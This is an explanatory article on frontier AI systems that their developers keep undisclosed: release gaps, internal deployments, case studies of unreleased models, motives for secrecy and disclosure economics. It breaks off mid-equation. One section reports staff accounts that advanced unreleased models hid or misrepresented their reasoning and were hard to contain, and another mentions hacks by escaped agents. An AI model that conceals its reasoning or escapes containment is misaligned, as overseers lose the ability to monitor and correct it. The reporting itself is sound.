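# Undisclosed development of powerful AI by private actors, and its effects on markets and international power

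## What an undisclosed AI system is

An undisclosed AI system is one whose existence, capabilities or uses its developer keeps secret from people outside the organisation. Every leading AI company has such systems some of the time, because a new model spends weeks or months inside the company before customers can use it. Most of these secrets are short-lived and fairly unremarkable. The harder cases differ in degree. A company, or several together, might hold a system far ahead of anything the public has seen and use it in markets, in negotiations or to build its successor, while rivals and governments plan as if it did not exist.

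The best-known developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceXAI (Grok). They compete to build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

### From training run to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides its development into stages. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no specialisation. In post-training, developers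 show the model chosen examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and keep testing until it meets their specification. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and a chat window, to make an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. A company can therefore build an undisclosed system by adding private tools to a publicly known model.

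In practice the stages overlap, and staff start using a model well before it is finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, gives an example. During training, the company saved successive snapshots of the model and also had a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Early signs of strong capability worried the company, so before it opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026, it held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Outside groups, including government bodies, also tested the model. On 7 April Anthropic published the card and announced that it would not make the model generally available.

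An internal deployment began on 24 February. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the public also has access. Writers disagree about whether the term should cover models the public can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits it to systems available only to the developer, though it suggests that the word "deploy" in most existing laws may be broad enough to cover such systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test should be whether a model does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, rather than whether the developer has exclusive access. It calls a model that only the developer can use "unreleased". This definition of internal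 deployment suits the study of secrecy better, because a model on public sale can still be used inside the company in ways that no customer knows about.

The release gap is the time between when a company first has a capability internally and when the public can use it. The gap can continue after the company discloses the capability. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before its announcement. The announcement on 7 April did not end the release gap, because the public still could not use the model.

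### Measuring the computing behind a model

Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, making it the largest known run at the time. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch's data would not include an undisclosed run, so a larger one may have existed.

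FLOP measure an amount of work. To measure the capacity to do it, analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak rate ÷ H100's peak rate)

Google's TPUv7 runs about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Together, the two units determine how long a training run takes. If each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100,000 of them would take about 145 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and a million would take about two weeks.

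Some companies have that many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (plausible range 1.25 to 2.2 million). It also estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year roughly evenly between research and serving users. Training and running a model both take chips, so a company with a fixed number of them must choose how many to use for customers and how many for its own staff. It doesn't have to tell anyone what it chooses.

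### What the developer hides, and from whom

Calling a system secret is vague unless it is clear what the developer is hiding and from whom. The developer may be hiding information from the public, investors, rivals, the home government or foreign governments, and what it hides can vary independently of whom it hides it from.

| What the developer hides | What outsiders fail to learn | Who outside may know all the same |
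|---|---|---|
| The project's existence | That this organisation is building advanced AI at all | Financial backers, chip suppliers |
| The model's existence | That a new model has come out of training | Testers and government bodies with early access |
| Its capabilities | How well it performs, above all where it beats public models | Evaluators bound by confidentiality |
| Its uses | Which tasks staff give it, and how much freedom it has | Regulators who receive private reports |
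| The scale of its use | How many copies run, and on how much compute | Cloud companies that rent out the chips, in part |

The number of copies of a model that a developer runs is easy to overlook. A hundred thousand copies of a model that writes good research code, running day and night, are closer to a second workforce than to the convenience that one copy offers an engineer. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers report what share of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models, along with the models' test scores, their tasks and the number of employees with access.

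Outsiders learn about a released product from users, journalists, researchers and competitors, without the company's help. As Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders rely on what the company chooses to tell them. The company may inform some outsiders and not others. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, which the public could not use at the time, for a risk report published in May 2026.

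*Under the Radar*, a think-tank paper from the America First Policy Institute written after a round of US executive action in June 2026, is mainly concerned with whether the home government knows about a model. It defines undisclosed models as those available and known only to a company's staff, and it complains that Washington can learn of a new capability after thousands of employees have. It also raises the possibility that a foreign state could steal such a model before the home government knew it existed.

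### Confidentiality, withholding and deception

Most company secrets have nothing to do with hidden AI systems. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data for Mythos Preview only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. This is ordinary commercial confidentiality about how the company made the model, and the model's card describes at length what it can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that some limits on disclosure are necessary to protect trade secrets, but adds that they make independent study harder.

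Trade secrets can also be signs of an undisclosed model. Charnock and colleagues observe that details of how a company divides its compute could alert competitors to a new training run well before release. A company that withholds those details as a trade secret also hides evidence of the model.

A company may also announce a model without releasing it. In 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and *The Hidden AI Frontier*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that the public would wait months to use it. Because the model and its result were publicly known, rivals could react and officials could ask questions, which they cannot do about a model they have never heard of.

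Calling an AI system "undisclosed" describes it without accusing its developer of wrongdoing. A company lies if it tells investors that its best model is the one on sale when it is not, but saying nothing about a newer model is not a lie. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check its report, although they think the incentive to mislead is weak because others can later hold a written report against the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticises developers who build in secret and announce only on release, but it accepts that responsible disclosure does not require announcing every capability immediately, just as security researchers do not publish a software flaw on the day they find it.

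### Five test cases

A model in routine testing before release counts as undisclosed for as long as outsiders do not know about it or what it can do. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public did, according to Stix and colleagues. A definition that includes this normal practice is still useful, because a model can affect the outside world even when its developer has no bad motive. METR argues that theft and misuse by insiders become possible once a company has the model, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) linked recent hacks by escaped OpenAI agents in part to a secret, unreleased model. The routine case differs from a troubling one in how long the secret lasts and how far ahead the model is.

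Mythos Preview after 7 April is an example of a model that has been announced but restricted to selected partners. Roughly 50 partners had access at first, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model's existence and main capabilities are public, so in those respects it is not an undisclosed system, even though access is restricted. It may still be partly undisclosed, because published test scores don't show how many copies the developer runs for itself or what work they do.

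A start-up with no product and no publications is harder to classify. The nearest real example is Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has publicly stated its plan to go straight to a safe superintelligence as its only product. Stix and colleagues infer that any earlier systems will very probably stay inside the company. The America First Policy Institute lists it among the developers whose work the US government cannot see, because it has never released a model. The project is therefore public, but its models are undisclosed, and an outsider cannot tell whether such a company is hiding a breakthrough or has not made one.

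A model that a trading firm builds for its own desks also meets the definition, even if most of what the firm protects is an ordinary trade secret. The firm has no customers for the model and no reason ever to release it, so no release date would end the secrecy. Meta also used its TestGen-LLM tool only in-house, on Instagram and Facebook code, but outsiders know about it because an academic paper describes it. A trading firm would give away its edge by publishing such a paper. A survey that looked only at AI companies could easily miss the firm's system, which may or may not be powerful.

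The last case is a consortium in which several firms pool chips and staff under a neutral name. The name may be publicly registered and the member firms may be famous, but nobody outside knows that they are training a frontier model together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) sorts possible checks by target and separates covert projects from declared organisations. A consortium of this kind falls partly into both categories because its members are publicly known but their joint project is covert. Counting chips by owner would not be enough to identify the project, since the user of a chip is often not its owner. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In the definition, "the organisation that built it" has to mean all the members together, or else a secret shared among five companies would count as disclosed. Their shareholders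 and governments still count as outsiders.

### What makes a system powerful

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that at least matches people at most cognitive tasks, but the term is too loosely defined to mark the point at which a hidden system matters. Stix and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition, which requires systems "generally smarter than humans", and Google DeepMind's, which requires only that a system be as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A company with a very strong system could truthfully deny having AGI under one definition and admit it under the other.

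AI systems are also uneven in ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the capabilities of current systems as "jagged", because the same system can excel at hard tests and fail at simple tasks, and as unlikely to be captured by any single measure. A system can therefore be decisive in one field and unremarkable in the rest. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which did not require settling whether it was AGI. Nor does that question need settling for a system that speeds up AI research, one that persuades people unusually well, or one that forecasts prices a little better than the market does. It is more useful to describe what a system can do, at what scale, and how far it exceeds what others have.

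In outline, the America First Policy Institute's proposal would require a company to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats the company's own best on the US government's classified tests. A company could not avoid disclosure by disputing what the system should be called, or by saying that it is unfinished or not meant for release. But the tests measure only cyber capability. The institute wants similar tests for other dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons, as those capabilities advance. Until such tests exist, a model that was mediocre at hacking but superb at persuasion or trading could stay below the threshold.

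## How far unreleased systems run ahead of public ones

In the cases with usable dates, the release gap ranges from about seven weeks to more than six months. Part of that variation depends on which start and end dates are used, since a capability can first appear in a half-trained snapshot that a few engineers use, and it can reach the public in one field long before another.

### Evidence before 2026

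The usual historical reference point is GPT-4, for which Stix and colleagues reported a six-month gap before its release in March 2023. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He gave no data for this estimate, and he expected companies to keep the first AGI secret for longer. His interval ends at the announcement, so the gap before release would be at least as long and often longer.

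OpenAI announced its olympiad result in July 2025, the month of the contest, so the gap for that model may have been short on Kokotajlo's measure. The release gap was longer. IAPS noted that when OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship model, in early August, its own staff still had a model that was better at mathematics.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline of any recent model, partly because details of it leaked. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about the model in a publicly searchable data store. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), the draft described a model that had finished training, was expensive to run and was not ready for general release. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and said a small group of early-access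 customers was already trying it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff first had the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | 0 |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak and Anthropic confirms the model | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and limits access to selected partners | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a comparable model with extra safeguards, to everyone | 105 |
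| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1, still with blocks on offensive hacking | 189 |

The formal announcement came 42 days after staff first used the model, less than half of Kokotajlo's lower bound. The true interval was somewhat longer, since Anthropic had noticed the model's strength during training. Even so, this case suggests his range was too high for announcements, at least at a company that publishes as much as Anthropic does.

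Anthropic delayed a public release while it worked on safeguards. In late May it said it had made "swift progress" on them and would offer models of this class to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 9 June it released one new model in two forms. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, and everyone else got Fable 5. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

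The gap closed for some skills and stayed open for others. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the filters do not trigger, so the public got Mythos-level help with ordinary programming after about three and a half months. On hacking tasks, Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also made Fable 5 divert requests about frontier AI development, such as designing the systems that train large models, because it did not want to speed up competitors with weaker safeguards. Its own researchers therefore have a better tool for that work than their rivals can buy.

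Even within hacking, the gap depends on the task. More than six months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, the public had caught up at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. Anthropic tests its models on 228 open-source projects by asking them to find a flaw and then exploit it. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 found a flaw in 80.0% of attempts, and Opus 5, which the public can use, found one in 79.4%. But Mythos 5 achieved the most serious result, taking control of what the program does next, 13 times, compared with 4 times for Opus 5. In September Anthropic began letting ordinary Fable 5.1 users search source code for flaws, though its filters still blocked offensive uses.

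A release can also be reversed. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive page, records that access to both models stopped on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. If that record is right, the release gap reopened for reasons unrelated to the developer's plans.

### Model 2

Anthropic's next disclosure came on 14 August 2026 in a 186-page Risk Report, one of its periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. The report described two internal systems, Model 1, which was broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Model 2, which was better. Anthropic wrote of Model 2, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally," in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely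 trains and never means to release.

Anthropic staff used Model 2 extensively to write software, produce training data for other models and automate engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Risk Report described the company's position as of 15 July, so outsiders learned of Model 2 at least about a month later.

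Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this lead was equal to about a month of progress. A rougher calculation puts it at about seven weeks, based on the rate of improvement between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calculated in September that Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above Mythos 5, which the company had released 84 days earlier.

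Either figure could be mostly noise. In September Anthropic put Mythos 5 at 159.46, with a 95% interval from 156.30 to 165.46. That interval is about nine points wide, much larger than a lead of 1.5 points. When two models take the same tests, the difference between their scores can be more certain than their separate intervals suggest, but a month's lead measured this way is still weak evidence of a real gap.

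A second test, CoBench, is closer to what Model 2 was for. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a time when its engineers faced a real technical problem. The model must find the root cause, and another model grades its answer against the cause the engineers eventually found. Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, but it did not set that threshold by giving the test to human researchers.

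There are reasons to be cautious about the lead of 12.5 percentage points over Mythos 5. Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowers that model's score and makes any newer model with different strengths look better by comparison. Mythos 5 did worse than its predecessor, although it was the stronger model overall. In a later run, Opus 5 narrowly beat Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suspects that Mythos 5.1 scored lower simply because it ran shorter investigations.

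Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates Model 2, since Anthropic may not have bothered to train a purely internal model in every skill that customers want. He presumes it was several releases ahead for internal purposes. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" over Mythos 5 but said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. These accounts are fairly consistent if Model 2 had a small lead in general ability and a larger one in the company's own research. The research lead matters more because an internal model that is good at research can help build its successor, but the size of that lead is hard to establish.

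A release gap concerns a capability, so it can close even if the unreleased model is never released. Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying network with Mythos 5.1, went on general sale on 1 September. It beat Mythos 5's index score by a wider margin than Model 2 had. The scores come from different calculations and their error ranges overlap, but a publicly available model had probably matched Model 2 in general ability about seven weeks after 15 July. The gap in AI research may well have remained, since Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 only comparable to Mythos 5 in that area.

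### Mathematics that no public model had done

Benchmarks are becoming a poor guide to these leads. Anthropic said in the Risk Report that its most concrete tests no longer register improvements, which made it less confident in its assessment. In the second half of 2026, the most visible evidence of what unreleased models could do came from unsolved mathematical problems, which do not have a maximum score as benchmarks do.

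Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) described an attempt by an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The conjecture states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. The model failed to prove this, but did prove that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line. The previous best figure was 41.6%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

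OpenAI's results were broader. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day after a sign error. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. On those numbers, the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, with little human guidance.

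On 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's account of the failed attempt, the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reported that the proof was millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) appeared before any outsider had checked the work. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

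The proof shows that Anthropic had an extraordinary capability in-house, but not when it first had it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that Alpöge called the timing of the announcement "horrible" but could not bear to wait any longer, which suggests that the result existed for some time before 20 November. The August and November results also do not show how fast one system improved, because Anthropic may have used different models, and an expert worked with Claude on the proof. Measuring the lead in months would require knowing when a model could first do this work, which is private, and when a model available to customers can do it, which has not happened yet.

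### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

Four days after the Riemann announcement, Axios reported that some of these gaps might never close. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies described unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything on sale. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, which defeats a common way of monitoring them.

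Some staff thought the problems could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep the best models for internal use and sell only products built on them, in fields such as science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefits without direct access to the models, and the release gap for the underlying capability would have no planned end.

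OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed that the internal models were much stronger than the public ones.

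The report rests on anonymous sources and gives no scores or dates, and two dozen people are a small fraction of the two workforces. Its claim of a large lead is still plausible, given what both companies' unreleased models had just done in mathematics. The claim could also be consistent with the small lead that Anthropic measured for Model 2, because that measurement was from July and a company can train a much better model in four months. Safety concerns can also delay a launch, as in August, when OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities.

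### The cases nobody disclosed

The evidence above is public because a company published it, exposed it by accident, or had employees who talked to a reporter. Models that stayed secret do not appear in this record, so the longest gaps are the most likely to be missing. Companies also disclose models when it suits them. They usually describe a model when they are about to sell it, which makes gaps look short, or when it has done something spectacular, which makes leads look large.

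The sample is also skewed toward Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed reports and is the source of most of the dates and all the index scores. Its lead in July was about a month, but the lead at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a trading firm with no customers for its models could be longer.

Outside testing gives a little evidence of how far unreleased systems run ahead of public ones. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release and concluded that it was probably more capable than the public models of the time. Anthropic published these findings. But METR relied mainly on information that Anthropic had supplied, and the model it examined was about to go on sale.

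### Why the same delay matters more when progress speeds up

A gap measured in months does not by itself tell anyone how large the lead is. Suppose that some measurable capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles at a steady rate. The company's internal lead over the public is then

lead = 2^(release gap ÷ doubling time)

With a release gap of six months, the result depends heavily on the doubling time. The figures here are illustrative.

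| Doubling time | Doublings during the gap | Internal capability relative to public |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.86 | 1.8 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 3 | 8 times |

The company's lead in this example grows from 1.8 times to eightfold without any increase in secrecy. It tests and releases its models on the same schedule as before, but capability now grows more during the six-month gap. To keep the lead at 1.8 times when capability doubles every two months, the company would have to cut the gap to about seven weeks. That may be difficult if safeguards take as long to build as they did for Mythos Preview, when the public waited 15 weeks for a comparable model and longer for some of its skills.

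Being able to finish tasks eight times as long may be decisive in software and nearly useless in a field where progress depends on the speed of laboratory experiments. Progress on Anthropic's index has been roughly linear, so a fixed delay before release gives a fixed lead in points until progress speeds up.

Whether AI progress is accelerating is disputed. In September, Anthropic interpreted the jump in capability with Mythos Preview as a one-time gain, after which progress continued from a higher level at about the old rate. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it could attribute to AI, although it saw early signs of acceleration and warned that its indicators lag. In a survey, its staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, and METR suspected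 that the staff's estimates were too high.

In the scenario that worries Anthropic most, AI research automates itself and produces an "effective scaleup" of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year, according to a passage of its Risk Report that Mowshowitz quotes. If that growth were steady, a system six months ahead of public ones would have about 32 times their effective scale at the low end and 100,000 times at the high end. Effective scale is closer to a measure of the resources behind a model than of its ability, so a model with 32 times the scale is not necessarily 32 times as capable. But a delay that is routine today would still leave the public several generations behind the newest systems.

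## Why a company would hide a system, and why it would not

Keeping a model off the market and keeping its existence secret are separate decisions, and a good reason for one may be a poor reason for the other. A company that fears customers will copy or misuse a model can announce it and refuse to sell it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company has a reason to hide a model altogether only if it fears what others will do once they know about it. By not selling a model, a company gives up revenue and customer feedback, and if it also hides the model, it can't use it to attract investors or recruits.

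### Copying and theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival with access to a model can do the same. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies listed the models each company had targeted. They accused DeepSeek of campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely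 with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of alleging that Beijing directed them.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation groundless the next day and said that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Chinese documents support at least part of the US account. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the output of American models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Such records are better evidence that the practice is common than of how much it contributed to any one model.

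Copying is attractive because most of the cost of a frontier model comes from finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A follower that learns from the leader can skip many failed experiments, so Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. Only MiniMax clearly did, and they regard three companies as too few to support a conclusion.

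A company can stop distillation by not selling a model, without hiding that the model exists. So far the leading companies have mostly preferred to sell. While the alleged copying was going on, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times its revenue a year earlier, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. White House official Michael Kratsios also argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

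A company has more reason to hide a model whose main skill is AI research, because selling it speeds up competitors, whether or not they copy it. IAPS asked why a company would give rivals the tools that accelerate its own work, and pointed to a coding assistant that Google trained on its private data and kept for its engineers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that the leading companies expect to make far more money by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. If they are right, the revenue they give up by keeping a research model in-house is small by comparison. Anthropic chose a compromise for Fable 5, selling the model but blocking its use for frontier AI development.

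A thief can steal a model's weights without being a customer. Several leaks show that company networks are vulnerable. IAPS cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and a US government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Secrecy gives some protection, since a thief is less likely to look for a model he has never heard of, but it probably gives little against a foreign intelligence service that already watches every leading developer. IAPS also warns that isolating a company's networks to prevent theft could slow its research and put off talented recruits who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

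### Rivals, governments and the public

A company may hide a model's existence because it fears that revealing it would make rivals race faster. Denain and Wu note that just learning that something is possible helps a competitor, which can then concentrate on achieving it. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would keep quiet partly because they feared rivals would try harder to catch up. He once thought openness was harmful for the same reason, but now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless.

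Spending figures support his change of mind. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so an announcement is unlikely to make them spend much more. It could still change how they use their compute. If a company revealed that a neglected method had produced a breakthrough, its competitors could move thousands of chips to that method within days. A company therefore has more reason to hide how it achieved something than to hide the achievement, unless the achievement reveals the method.

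Hiding a system makes hiring harder. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could automate AI research without outsiders noticing, observes that people like to work on something important and well known, and that a successful product reminds them to look at the company's job page. The author expects this to matter less as AI systems take over more of the work. Until then, a project that can't tell applicants what they would work on competes for staff against companies that can. In a related warning to investors, Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees at the end of September, said that many of them had joined for its safety mission and might leave if they came to feel that the company was not living up to it, Nolan reported.

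A company may also hide a system from its own government. The same essay suggests that executives could fear a forced slowdown, or nationalisation, in which the state would take control of the model. But the government is the riskiest audience to deceive. Kokotajlo points out that if a company hid the system from the president and an employee then revealed it, the White House might shut the project down. If the president already knew from the company, he or she would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. On this reasoning, even a company with bad intentions would tell a few people at the top of government and hide the system from everyone else. Nationalisation would not necessarily make the system public either, since large military projects are usually secret.

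Another reason for a company to hide a system is to avoid public anger. Patel expects AI to start automating some white-collar jobs from end to end within a year or two, though he notes that the data do not show this happening yet. Each release might then bring more job losses and demands for regulation, while secret research would attract less attention. But if the secret got out, the company would have to answer for hiding the system as well as for the technology itself.

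Danger is the best-supported motive for hiding a system, given the doubts among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Misuse already occurs. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Danger justifies restricting access to a model, but it gives no obvious reason to conceal that the model exists. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills worried that executives would instead put profit ahead of safety and release too much.

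A company that withholds a model also loses what it could have learned from users. Kokotajlo accepts that secrecy would be difficult if training an AGI required learning from millions of customer conversations, though he doubts that it will. Patel says that before launch a company must build filters, interfaces and secure links to its cloud partners, and must train the model in skills such as designing slides, which its own researchers hardly need. This suggests that a company building a general assistant learns a lot from customers who use those skills, while one building an automated researcher can learn most of what it needs from its own staff, who would lose research time if it released the model.

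### Why silence can give a company away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, almost no firm can gain by staying silent about what it knows. Suppose that firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each firm knows its own value and can prove it for free but cannot lie. If every firm stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 0.5, for each. Firms worth more than 0.5 would therefore gain by proving it. Investors would then know that the silent firms were worth at most 0.5 and would pay only 0.25 for each. Firms worth more than 0.25 would now disclose their value, the price would halve again, and so on towards zero. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leads investors to treat silence as bad news.

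On this theory, an AI company with a breakthrough would announce it. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit the theory well, because anyone can verify a computer-checked proof for themselves by running it.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). A firm might lose profits, for example, because competitors learn from its announcement. If disclosure costs every firm 0.1, firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent and investors price them at their average value, 0.1. A firm worth exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether it stays silent or discloses and pays the cost.

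Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) found another exception, which arises when outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is free, but half of the firms don't know their own value and cannot prove that they don't. Investors then cannot assume the worst about a silent firm. Informed firms worth less than about 0.41 stay silent along with the uninformed ones, and investors pay about 0.41 for any silent firm. Outsiders likewise cannot tell whether Safe Superintelligence has anything to disclose.

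In both models, the best informed firms still disclose. A company would hide its strongest system only if disclosure were especially costly for the most valuable firms. Suppose disclosure costs 0.1 for firms worth up to 0.9 and 0.7 for firms worth more. The higher cost could represent rivals changing course, thieves taking an interest or a government stepping in once a capability passes some level.

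Call the price of a silent firm p. A firm worth up to 0.9 speaks only if its value minus 0.1 is more than p, so the cut-off is t = p + 0.1. Suppose for now that firms above 0.9 also stay silent. The silent firms are then those between 0 and t and those between 0.9 and 1, and p is their average value:

p = (t²/2 + 0.095) ÷ (t + 0.1)

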